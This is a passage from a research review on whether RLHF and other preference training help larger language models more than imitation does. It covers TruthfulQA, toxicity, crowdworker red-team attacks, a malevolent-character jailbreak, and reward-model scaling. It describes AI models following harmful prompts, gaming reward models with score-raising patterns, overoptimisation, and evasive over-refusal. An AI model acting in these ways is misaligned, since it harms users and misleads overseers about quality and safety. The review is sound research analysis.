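| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 | +0.49 |
| Imitation | 4.26 | 4.41 | +0.15 |
| Preference training | 4.86 | 5.25 | +0.39 |
| Preference training minus imitation | 0.60 | 0.84 | +0.24 |
| Preference training minus pretrained | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.10 |

Preference training's lead over imitation grew by 0.24 points between 1.3B and 6.7B. Length accounts for part of the lead at both sizes, since the preference-trained summaries were 28 characters longer at 1.3B and 48 characters longer at 6.7B. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much an extra 100 characters raised each policy's ratings. The lead still grows after adjusting for length, from 0.41 to 0.66 with the imitation policies' estimates and from 0.24 to 0.42 with the preference-trained policies' estimates.

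Preference training improved on the pretrained models by slightly less at the larger size. Its lead over imitation widened because the 6.7B imitation policy scored lower than the pretrained model that was only given examples in its prompt. A plausible explanation is that the larger model learned habits from Reddit summaries that suited news articles less well than its pretrained behavior. If so, the wider gap reflects how imitation transfers to a new kind of text more than a growing benefit from preference training. The comparison also covers only two sizes and has no error bars on the averages, so changes of one or two tenths of a point are too small to interpret with much confidence.

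### Truthful and informative answers

Ouyang and colleagues charted labelers' preferences at all three model sizes, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to imitation at each. They gave the exact win rate over imitation only for the comparison with the 175B model, so their results show that InstructGPT had an advantage more clearly than they show how that advantage changed with size. They also report that the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3 than in the main test.

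The automatic tests have exact scores for every model size. The most relevant is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can easily lead a model to repeat a common myth. Specially trained models judged whether each answer was true. They also judged whether it was informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by never answering.

The team tested two versions of preference training, ordinary RLHF and one they call InstructGPT, which mixed in updates that made pretraining text more probable to reduce the alignment tax. They also tried three prompts: six example questions with answers, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and both together. Each cell below lists the results for 1.3B, 6B and 175B, in that order. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, and the last two show leads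 over imitation in percentage points.

| Prompt | Imitation | RLHF | InstructGPT | RLHF's lead | InstructGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 26.7, 25.3, 27.1 | 52.4, 57.4, 75.2 | 28.5, 46.4, 68.9 | 25.7, 32.1, 48.1 | 1.8, 21.1, 41.8 |
| Instruction | 28.2, 21.3, 25.7 | 55.9, 18.7, 38.2 | 33.9, 35.0, 49.4 | 27.7, −2.6, 12.5 | 5.7, 13.7, 23.7 |
| Both | 28.8, 31.9, 20.6 | 78.9, 70.4, 58.8 | 24.2, 39.9, 31.5 | 50.1, 38.5, 38.2 | −4.6, 8.0, 10.9 |

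InstructGPT's lead over imitation grew at each step in size with all three prompts. This is the most consistent evidence in the four studies that scores rise faster with model size under preference training than under imitation. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since with 817 questions the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.5 points. The lead also grows in log-odds. With the example prompt, it rises from 0.09 at the smallest size to 1.79 at the largest.

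Ordinary RLHF does not show the same pattern. From 1.3B to 175B, its lead grew with the example prompt but shrank with each of the others. Much of the difference comes from refusals to answer. With the instruction alone, 92.8% of the 6B RLHF model's answers were true but only 18.7% were also informative, so it must have declined most of the questions. The model had been instructed to do this when unsure, so whether the refusals count as a failure depends on how many of those questions it could have answered correctly.

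The same issue affects the imitation models. When the prompt contained examples, their share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed with size, but their share of true answers rose from 32.4% to 51.5%. Larger imitation models were therefore more cautious but no more useful on this test. When the prompt had both examples and the instruction, 85.2% of the 175B imitation model's answers were true, compared with 61.0% of InstructGPT's. Imitation is therefore the better choice with this prompt if only avoiding falsehoods matters, and its advantage was larger at 175B than at 1.3B.

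How imitation's gain over the pretrained models changes with size also depends on whether answers must be informative as well as true. With the example prompt, imitation increased the share of true and informative answers by 7.4 points at 1.3B and by 2.0 at 175B. Its gain in true answers, informative or not, rose from 1.2 points to 23.1 between the same sizes. Any claim that truthfulness improves more steeply with size under preference training than under imitation should therefore specify that answers must also be informative.

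Bai and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which removes this complication because a model cannot decline to choose. They found that RLHF improved the scores of large models and that the effect increased with size. Two laboratories using different models and data now agree, which makes it more likely that larger models gain more truthfulness from RLHF. But Bai and colleagues had no imitation-trained models, so they measured only the gain over models without preference training. Training on demonstrations of honest answers might have produced gains that increased with size in a similar way.

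### Toxic text

Preference learning showed no comparable benefit for toxicity in the InstructGPT study. Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete sentences from a dataset of potentially offensive openings and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic detector that rates text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text. Without any instruction, the preference-trained models were slightly more toxic than the imitation models at every size. InstructGPT, for instance, averaged 0.228 at 1.3B and 0.234 at 175B, compared with 0.198 and 0.211 for the imitation models. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful language, neither method was consistently less toxic, and the difference between them did not grow with size.

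A clear trend appeared only when the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language. With increasing size, the imitation models' average rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.256, while the ordinary RLHF models' average rose from 0.254 to 0.427. InstructGPT's score also rose overall, although it was higher at 6B than at 175B.

This result follows from the training data, in which labelers had ranked responses by putting helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. The preference model therefore rewarded obedience, and larger policies were probably better at understanding what the prompt asked for. In the final evaluations, the team told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. A steeper slope means that larger models do more of whatever the preference model rewards, which here included following harmful instructions.

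Low toxicity can also be a sign of poor writing. Among the 175B models, people rated the imitation model's completions the least toxic but also the least natural as continuations, and ranked them last overall. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been producing very short or degenerate text.

### Attacks on assistants of three sizes

Ganguli and colleagues tested harmlessness under more realistic pressure by recruiting 324 crowdworkers to talk to an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attempts in total, without knowing which model they had been assigned.

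They attacked four kinds of assistant at 2.7B, 13B and 52B:

- a plain pretrained model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a model prompted with 14 conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a best-of-16 assistant, for which a preference model picked the two least harmful of 16 replies from the prompted model
- an assistant trained with RLHF

The last two kinds of model both depend on preference data. The first two were not trained on demonstrations, so the closest thing to imitation was the context-distilled form of the prompted model. Ganguli and colleagues found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend for the other three kinds was flat. The study compares RLHF with prompting and with another use of preference data, but it does not show how an assistant trained on good demonstrations would have done.

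The trend also depends on the scorer. It appears when the preference model scores the assistant's replies and each conversation gets the score of its most harmful reply. Ganguli and colleagues note that good scores for the RLHF assistants are expected by design, because RLHF trained them to earn high scores from this kind of model. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant.

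This disagreement may mean that the larger assistants learned to score higher on the preference model without becoming noticeably safer to people, or that they did become safer but the human ratings were too inconsistent to show it.

Each combination of model size and type had at least 1,151 attacks, so if attacks were independent, the standard error of an average rating would be at most 0.06. The larger problem was that about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the ratings depended heavily on a few workers' standards. Ganguli and colleagues found that controlling for these workers didn't significantly change their main results.

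A more serious problem is that people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated 500 attacks on the 52B prompted assistant and 500 on the 52B RLHF assistant. The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the original attacker and the reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when each rating was reduced to success or failure. Even among the reviewers alone, it was only 0.55. This much disagreement could make a modest improvement in safety hard to detect.

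Attackers may also have adapted to the assistant. Askell and colleagues had found that the harmlessness prompt reduced toxicity on a fixed set of inputs, especially in large models. Under attack, however, the prompted model was no safer than the plain one, and at 52B the preference model scored it as slightly more harmful. People can try another approach after a refusal, so a gain measured on fixed inputs may shrink or disappear when they are involved. The RLHF assistants also had such weaknesses. In informal testing, the model produced offensive text when the researchers asked it to play a malevolent character, an attack that does not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

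The best-of-16 assistants were the hardest to attack overall on both measures. Ganguli and colleagues believe this was often because they were evasive. The study measured harm but not helpfulness, so an assistant could score well while being of little use. In the preference model's scores, RLHF had caught up with best-of-16 by 52B, so RLHF's steep slope partly reflects a lower starting point.

### Larger policies and larger preference models

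Askell and colleagues expected preference training to help larger models more because larger preference models would be better judges. The four studies differ in how they set the preference model's size, so some test this explanation better than others.

Stiennon and colleagues always used a preference model of the same size as the policy. The 6.7B summariser did better than the 1.3B one, but it was trained with a better preference model and also started from a more capable network. This comparison can't separate the two effects.

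Ouyang and colleagues used one 6B preference model for policies of every size, partly to isolate the effect of policy size. They had also found 175B preference models less stable to train, and using one would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, 6B preference models had produced equally strong policies. A larger preference model therefore cannot explain why InstructGPT's lead on TruthfulQA grew with policy size. The larger policies must have gained more from the same preference model, perhaps because they already contained more correct information that training could bring out.

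Ganguli and colleagues again matched the size of the preference model to that of the policy, the model that writes the replies, in both their RLHF and their best-of-16 assistants. Best-of-16 tests the preference model more directly because it leaves the policy unchanged. Both models grew about 19-fold between the smallest and largest versions, yet the best-of-16 assistants became no harder to attack. If a better preference model were enough to make alignment improve more steeply with size, these assistants should have improved at least somewhat.

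There are two possible reasons why it did not. The evasive replies may already have been so safe at 2.7B that there was little left to gain. If so, the test could not have detected a better judge. The writer may also have become more capable of harm as it grew, cancelling out the judge's improvement, although the prompted model's own flat trend gives little sign of this.

The source of the preference data could also have affected the RLHF slope. Ganguli and colleagues trained preference models of all three sizes on comparisons between replies from the 52B prompted model. The largest RLHF assistant started from that same model, so at first its replies closely resembled those its preference model was trained on. The 2.7B assistant wrote different and presumably weaker text, which its preference model may have scored less reliably. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from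 a closer match between the assistant's replies and the preference data. A study could test this by collecting new comparisons at each size, though each preference model would then have different training data.

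## The case that preference training gains less as models grow

Ouyang and colleagues trained all their policies against one 6B preference model, and InstructGPT's lead over imitation on TruthfulQA grew with policy size. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also used a fixed preference model but found that larger policies gained less from preference training. Their largest policies, with about 200 billion parameters, gained less than half as many points as those with 9 billion.

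### Why larger policies might have less to gain

Pretraining may already supply much of what preference training would add. Askell and colleagues found that larger models did better on their comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness even without alignment training. A model that starts out better has less room to improve. Suppose every good response scores one point above every bad one and β is 0.5. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, training then multiplies the odds of a good response by e², or about 7.4. A small policy whose responses are good 50% of the time reaches 88%, a gain of 38 points, while a large policy that starts at 90% reaches 98.5%, a gain of 8.5 points.

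In log-odds, both policies gain 2. If larger policies also gain less in log-odds, something must be weakening the training itself, possibly errors in the preference model. When a policy answers a question correctly half the time, half of all pairs of its answers contain one right and one wrong. When it answers correctly 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs do. In the other pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their scores comes from style or from the preference model's mistakes. A larger policy may also make subtler errors, which the preference model is less likely to detect.

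The training method can amplify this noise. Hou and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and rescaled each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If four correct answers get almost identical scores, this rescaling makes the tiny differences between them matter as much as the difference between right and wrong answers to other prompts. They didn't test this mechanism, but they suspect that inaccurate preference models add a lot of noise to policy training.

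### Policies from 9 to 200 billion parameters

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used GLM models with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained each model first by imitation and then with RLHF, using the same preference model and training procedure at every size. About 40% of their data was general conversation, 30% maths and 30% code. For conversation, where quality depended on people's preferences, the preference model learned from ranked pairs of answers. For maths and code, it learned to predict whether each answer was correct.

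The team measured the average improvement on three reasoning tests: MATH (competition problems), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). With a 32B preference model, the gain fell steadily from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B one. The gain also fell as policies grew when the preference model had 200B parameters, as many as the largest policy. Every policy had first been trained by imitation, so these gains measure what preference training added at each size.

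More training did not help much either. Hou and colleagues trained on a set of over 200,000 prompts they had collected. As training went on, the policy's score from the preference model rose steadily, but its results on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Going from one to four sampled answers per prompt helped more than going from four to sixteen.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance saw the same problem with far more data in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added 5 million new prompts to an original million and got no improvement from RLHF. Performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined. The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored higher than reference answers that should have been hard to beat. The researchers read these answers and found that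 many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. Training worked better when they added only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and got worse again when they added 20% or 50%.

These plateaus appear as the amount of training increases, and they may come at different points for different model sizes. Hou and colleagues tested extra prompts on 9B policies, so their results don't show how soon a 200B policy would level off.

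Hou and colleagues also conclude that RLHF scales less well than imitation, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the policy-size result. They compare RLHF's plateau with the scaling trends that earlier studies found for imitation, including work by Yuan and colleagues (2023) on mathematical reasoning. They did not test whether imitation kept improving when given the same growing set of prompts. Their experiments therefore show that preference training added less to larger imitation-trained policies, but not that more imitation would have added more for the same effort.

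### Whether the decline depends on the unit

Hou and colleagues list starting scores only for the 9B policy, but checking whether the gain also shrank in log-odds requires them for every policy. The table shows the 9B policy's results with a 32B preference model and four sampled answers per prompt. The average gain is 4.5 points, close to the 4.4 in the policy-size experiment.

| Test | Imitation | After RLHF | Gain in points |
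|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2% | 53.5% | 5.3 |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 32.6% | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0% | 24.3% | 3.3 |
| Average | 32.3% | 36.8% | 4.5 |

RLHF raised the 9B policy's average score by about 0.20 in log-odds and removed 6.6% of its errors. For the 200B policy's 1.9-point gain to be as large in log-odds, its average would have had to start at about 88%. That would be extraordinary for an imitation-trained model from 2024 on tests this hard, so the gain probably did shrink in log-odds. To remove the same share of errors, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%. This is also high, but less implausible, so the decline is less certain by that measure.

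A developer may care less about the size of the gain than about reaching a required standard. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much fine-tuning compute Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters needed to bring their rate of false answers below a fixed target. The compute needed was proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.05, so it fell only slightly as models grew. This advantage of larger models was much weaker when the target depended on each model's initial error rate, so much of it came from starting closer to the fixed target. Canale used one training method for each risk and did not compare preference training with imitation, but the result shows how a large model can gain fewer points than a small one and still need no more compute to reach the standard.

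### Smaller gains on a preference model's scale

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar decline in an experiment that did not measure gains in percentage points. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used the 6B preference model from the InstructGPT study in place of people. They trained smaller preference models on its choices, then optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against one of these smaller models. Both policies had already been trained to imitate InstructGPT's demonstrations. The researchers then scored the policies' responses with the original 6B preference model.

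The 6B policy started with a higher score than the 1.2B policy but gained less before its score peaked, whether the preference model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. The difference in gains was clearest with best-of-N sampling. The larger policy did not overoptimise more, since both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points.

Because these scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, differences between them are log-odds, apart from a constant factor that Gao and colleagues introduced by rescaling. The larger policy therefore also gained less in log-odds, at least according to the model used in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may only be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, in which case preference training would start from a better position without becoming more powerful.

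Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and acknowledge that they could have missed a trend. The results were scored by a model rather than by people. That model was no larger than the 6B policy, so its scores may not reflect some of that policy's improvements.

The InstructGPT study used the same kind of prompts and demonstrations, with policies of almost the same sizes. But preference training's lead over imitation on TruthfulQA was larger at 6B parameters than at 1.3B, so a fixed preference model does not by itself make larger policies gain less on every measure. The two results are compatible if a larger policy already writes responses that people generally like but has more unused knowledge for training to bring out.

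### Other tests across policy sizes

An experiment with search agents is closer to the 2021 comparison of judges. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to gather evidence by asking a series of questions. The agents first imitated good questions, then trained with DPO on pairs in which the better question led to better results, such as finding all the required evidence sooner. The researchers compared two model sizes by measuring how much more accurately each model ranked such pairs after DPO than after imitation.

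Ranking accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points at 8B and 3.1 at 32B. When the two questions in a pair had similar lengths, the gains were 5.9 and 0.9 points, so the 32B model may have learned mainly to favour questions of a certain length. Levy and colleagues did not test whether the gains differed between the two sizes, but their confidence intervals suggest a difference of about 0.5 standard errors on all pairs and 1.8 on pairs of similar length, if the two results are independent. With one training run at each size, this is weak evidence that the gain shrank, but there is no sign that it grew.

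The pairs were also labeled automatically rather than by people. Two people who judged a sample of them agreed with each other on 68%. One agreed with the automatic labels on 65% and the other on 68%. Better performance on these pairs is therefore only loosely related to what people would prefer.

The same study suggests that changes in gain with model size may not be specific to preference training. Levy and colleagues applied one imitation recipe to models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured how much more of the required evidence the trained models found than the same models given only a prompt. On one set of questions, the gain fell from 11.0 points at the smallest size to 4.9 at the largest. On another, it rose from 3.1 to 8.0. Someone who saw only the first set could have concluded that imitation also helps larger models less.

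Shen and colleagues' results with better prompts count against a general decline in gains as models grow. They improved their RLHF recipe by selecting prompts with low scores and by training on code and maths early. On one set of tests, the new recipe beat ordinary RLHF by 1.1 points for policies of 25 and 150 billion parameters alike. On a harder set, it added 1.2 points for the smaller policy and 1.4 for the larger. The gains were also about equal in log-odds, even though the researchers used only the smaller policy to select the prompts. But the comparison was between two versions of RLHF, so it doesn't show how much RLHF as a whole gained over imitation at either size.

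*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) includes the imitation baseline that this comparison lacks. At 3B, models trained by imitation got 18.0% of answers right and models trained with DPO got 16.0%. At 7B, imitation reached 76.4% and DPO reached 83.9%. Imitation improved the 7B model by only 0.6 points, so here imitation was the method that added little at the larger size. However, both methods scored 34.0% at 0.5B, about twice their 3B scores. Something unusual probably affected the 3B models, which may partly explain the reversal between 3B and 7B.

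*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learned more from the same amount of compute or data when trained on mathematical reasoning rather than human preferences, although each further increase in size helped less. This suggests that large models have no general difficulty learning from reinforcement, which makes limited room for improvement and errors in the preference model more likely explanations for Hou and colleagues' result.

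Creative writing is a better test of preferences, because stories differ by degrees and have no correct answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using language models to choose the better of two drafts. A separate 32B model, trained on Reddit users' votes, rated the stories. They found that the apparent gain can depend heavily on when training stops. In one experiment, the Elo rating of a 4B policy trained with a 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at the same step. If large and small policies peak at different times, comparing them at a fixed step could misstate the difference in their gains.

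### Reasoning scores and human preferences

Hou and colleagues report their policy-size trend for reasoning tasks. Maths and code answers are binary data, either right or wrong, and preference models had no advantage on binary data in the 2021 study. That study therefore gives no reason to expect growing gains on MATH or LiveCodeBench, and a decline there doesn't contradict its finding about ranked data.

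Results on reasoning tests may also be a poor guide to general conversation. Hou and colleagues tested some of their policies on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well assistants meet users' needs, after removing its reasoning questions. Sampling 16 answers per prompt usually helped on the reasoning tests but significantly lowered scores on AlignBench, so policy size might also have opposite effects on the two kinds of test.

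This objection applies less to Gao and colleagues, whose prompts covered a wide range of instructions and whose scores came from a model of human preferences. Their experiment is smaller, but it is better evidence that larger policies improve less on what preference training targets.

### What the experiments hold fixed

Askell and colleagues increased the size of the judge while keeping the fine-tuning data the same. Hou and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, increased the size of the policy while keeping the judge the same. A larger judge can rank responses better even if a larger policy gains less from any given judge.

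As an example with invented numbers, suppose preference training closes half the gap between a policy's initial quality and a limit set by the preference model.

| Policy | Preference model | Initial quality | Limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Large | Small | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| Large | Large | 60 | 100 | 20 |

Enlarging only the policy reduces the gain from 15 to 5, while enlarging both the policy and the preference model raises it from 15 to 20. If the large preference model's limit were 80, enlarging both would instead reduce the gain to 10. The gain grows only if the preference model's limit rises faster than the policy's initial quality.

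The decline that Hou and colleagues found with a 200B preference model doesn't settle this, because they also kept that model fixed while the policies grew. The relevant comparison is between a small policy with a small preference model and a large policy with a large one. There is some evidence that larger preference models raise the limit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7B policy did better on a test of general assistance with a 72B preference model than with a 7B one. On AlignBench, however, Hou and colleagues got better policies from a 9B preference model than from a 32B one. They suspect the 32B model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

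## Whether better preference models make better assistants

Preference training can improve a policy more if a larger preference model raises the limit on what the policy can learn. Askell and colleagues assumed this when they treated the success of larger preference models as a good sign for reinforcement learning. Their reasoning requires that preference models improve with size and that the policies trained against them improve as a result.

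### Accuracy and loss as preference models grow

The summarisation study has the most direct measurements of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, over a range of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. At those rates, a developer would need about three times as much data to match the effect of doubling the model. The 6.7B model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

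Larger preference models were also better at detecting small improvements. When labelers made small edits that improved summaries, the 1.3B model preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 82.8%, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But the 6.7B model was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

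Askell and colleagues found the uneven curves in loss, not accuracy. Their 52B model's loss was off the trend on public data from StackExchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Wikipedia, but the model still did significantly better than the smaller models after fine-tuning on other datasets. A preference model's loss on one dataset therefore only partly predicts how well it will learn another.

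In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University used larger models and much more data. They made 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained preference models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass through these pairs, and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The table shows how the loss changed as the training data increased.

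| Type of test | What the judge has to recognise | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off the point | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | Correct answers in code, maths, science and instruction following | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
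| Subjective (3 sets) | Answers that people or GPT-4 preferred | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law in the amount of training data. Three model sizes are too few to establish a similar law for size, but size clearly helped on the objective tests, where only the 72B model kept improving on all of them.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did fit a law for model size. Their method, POLAR, first teaches a judge to recognise whether two responses to a prompt came from the same language model. The judge then learns from people's rankings of responses. When it scores a new response, it compares it with a reference answer to the same prompt. The researchers trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first stage and fitted this equation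 to their loss:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

N is again the number of parameters. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 2.9%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 9.3%. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.99 out of a possible 1. The equation predicts how well a judge can tell language models apart, but not how often it will agree with people. Finished judges with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters had similar accuracy when the team tested them on human preferences.

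### Why subjective preferences show no clear trend

The subjective tests are the closest to what people want from an assistant, so the flat results there are the most serious problem for the first step. The results may be flat because loss is a misleading measure. If a judge ranks 70% of pairs correctly and its two scores always differ by 1 point, its average loss is 0.61. If the scores differ by 3 points and the accuracy stays at 70%, the loss rises to 0.95, because the judge is more confident when it is wrong. A larger judge could therefore become more accurate without its loss falling.

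Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. Early in training, their judges relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of pairs when the better answer was longer, but on only 57% when it was shorter. With more data and larger models, the judges relied less on length and formatting. The people and the AI model behind some of the subjective tests favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, so a judge that stops rewarding these features can seem to get worse.

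The team tested this by adjusting statistically for length, lists, headings and bold text. After the adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B one, except on GPT-4's preferences, where it was slightly behind. More training data still did not help, which the researchers call an open question. It is unclear whether the adjustment removes a bias or part of what people want, because someone who chooses a longer answer may be impressed by its length or may need the extra detail.

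Fine-tuning on preference data restores some of the benefit of size. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B judges on three public datasets, with and without the StackExchange stage, and reported accuracy after the style adjustment. On choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the 72B judges were 1.4 to 3.1 points more accurate than the 7B ones, or 0.4 to 0.9 points per doubling of model size. On pairs of right and wrong answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap was about 7 to 11 points.

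Larger judges therefore predict people's preferences better after fine-tuning, but size helps them much more with recognising correct answers. The gain per doubling is also smaller than the 1.8 points in the summarisation study, perhaps partly because Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of summaries that they had trained on. Wang and colleagues' judges likewise became more accurate with size on unseen StackExchange pairs. The trend is weakest when a judge has to predict the preferences of people other than those it learned from, which developers often need it to do.

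### The same policy with a larger judge

To test the second step, researchers have to change the scoring method and keep the policy's starting point the same. A large difference between scoring methods clearly matters. Stiennon and colleagues compared their preference models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences on only about 57% of pairs of summaries written by the imitation-trained models. When they used best-of-N sampling to select for ROUGE instead of a preference model's score, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

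The difference between a medium and a large preference model is smaller. Hou and colleagues used PPO, with four sampled answers per prompt, to train a 9B policy against 9B and 32B preference models. The policy averaged 50.7% on five tests after imitation, 52.3% after training with the 9B preference model and 53.5% with the 32B one. Both PPO-trained policies lost a little on one of the five, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU. On the other four, which test reasoning, the average gain was 2.1 points with the smaller preference model and 3.7 with the larger.

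The larger judge kept its advantage when the team used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no value model. But its lead under PPO on the reasoning tests narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.1 with 16 answers per prompt, so extra samples may partly make up for a weaker judge.

Dou and colleagues made a wider set of comparisons, training four policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters against several judges. They tested the policies on 20 benchmarks covering general tasks, instruction following, code, reasoning, maths and knowledge. The table also includes two public preference models, InternLM2-Reward and Skywork-Reward, and a conventional preference model that the team trained at two sizes and used with one 8B policy. The other rows from their study are averages over the four policies. Gains are in percentage points over the policy before training.

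| Judge | Sizes | Gain with smaller judge | Gain with larger judge | Extra gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, four reasoning tests | 9B, 32B | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Dou and colleagues, conventional | 1.8B, 7B | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Dou and colleagues, POLAR | 1.8B, 7B | 5.2 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7B, 20B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8B, 27B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

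The policy trained with the larger judge was better in 13 of the 14 individual comparisons behind these averages. The exception was a Llama policy, which did slightly worse with the 20B InternLM2-Reward than with the 7B version. Many of the differences are under a point, so any one of them could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The differences between released models are the hardest to interpret, because their developers may have changed other things besides size.

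The POLAR row also shows that a standard accuracy test can reveal little about how useful a judge is for training. The 1.8B and 7B versions predicted human preferences about equally well, but the 7B version improved every policy more, by about 0.6 to 3.6 points. Judges trained without POLAR's first stage were also competitive on the preference tests, but the policies trained against them were considerably worse.

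### Conversation and writing

Most of those benchmarks have right answers, and larger judges improve most at recognising right answers. The evidence on open-ended conversation is more mixed. The smaller of Hou and colleagues' two judges trained policies that scored higher on AlignBench, which is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues' subjective results were flat across judge sizes.

Wang and colleagues found that their larger judge chose better answers in best-of-N sampling. A 7B policy wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and the 7B and 72B judges each picked one. On Arena Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, the 72B judge's choices were significantly better. On AlpacaEval, a similar test that tends to reward longer answers, the difference became clear only after an adjustment for length. On AlpacaEval, the 72B judge's choices were best after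 it had trained on 0.6 million pairs, but on Arena Hard they kept improving until 10 million.

In another experiment, the team improved the preference model without enlarging it. They trained two 72B preference models on Alibaba's own data, one of which had first gone through the StackExchange stage, and used each to train a 32B policy. The policy scored higher on all eight benchmarks when its preference model had the extra stage. Its creative writing score rose from 73.5 to 78.1 and its code score from 56.6 to 64.5, while its AlpacaEval score barely changed. A better preference model can therefore improve open-ended writing, at least as scored by the language models used in these tests.

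### Why best-of-N gains are larger than training gains

Hou and colleagues also compared policy training with best-of-N sampling on the reasoning tests, using the same preference models for both. In training, the policy learned from N answers per prompt and then gave a single answer to each test question. Best-of-N sampling improved results far more, which suggested to the researchers that policy training could make much better use of the preference models.

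The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because best-of-N gets N attempts at every test question. Suppose a policy solves a problem in half its attempts. At least one of four independent attempts will be right 94% of the time, and a perfect judge would always pick a correct one. To match that, training would have to raise the policy's single-attempt success rate from 50% to 94%. The trained policy also has to apply what it learned from its training prompts to new questions, whereas best-of-N uses the judge directly on the test questions.

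Even so, the gap shows that the preference model's ability is not the only limit on the policy. The preference model could pick out better answers the policy could already write, but training did not make the policy write them reliably on the first attempt. Some of the improvement from a larger preference model can be lost in the same way. A developer who evaluates preference models only by best-of-N would then overestimate how much a larger one will improve the trained assistant.

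### Judge size and policy size varied separately

Raychev and colleagues ran the most systematic test of judge size in their study of story writing. They trained a 4B policy against judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a 4B judge. They trained one kind of judge by imitation to write only its verdict on two stories, and another by reinforcement learning to reason first. The policies learned through an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

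The separate 32B evaluator then rated the stories. The researchers averaged the Elo ratings of the five best snapshots from each of 16 training runs and fitted a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount with each doubling.

| Kind of judge | Elo per doubling of the judge | Elo per doubling of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 136 | 176 |
| Reasoning first | 116 | 119 |

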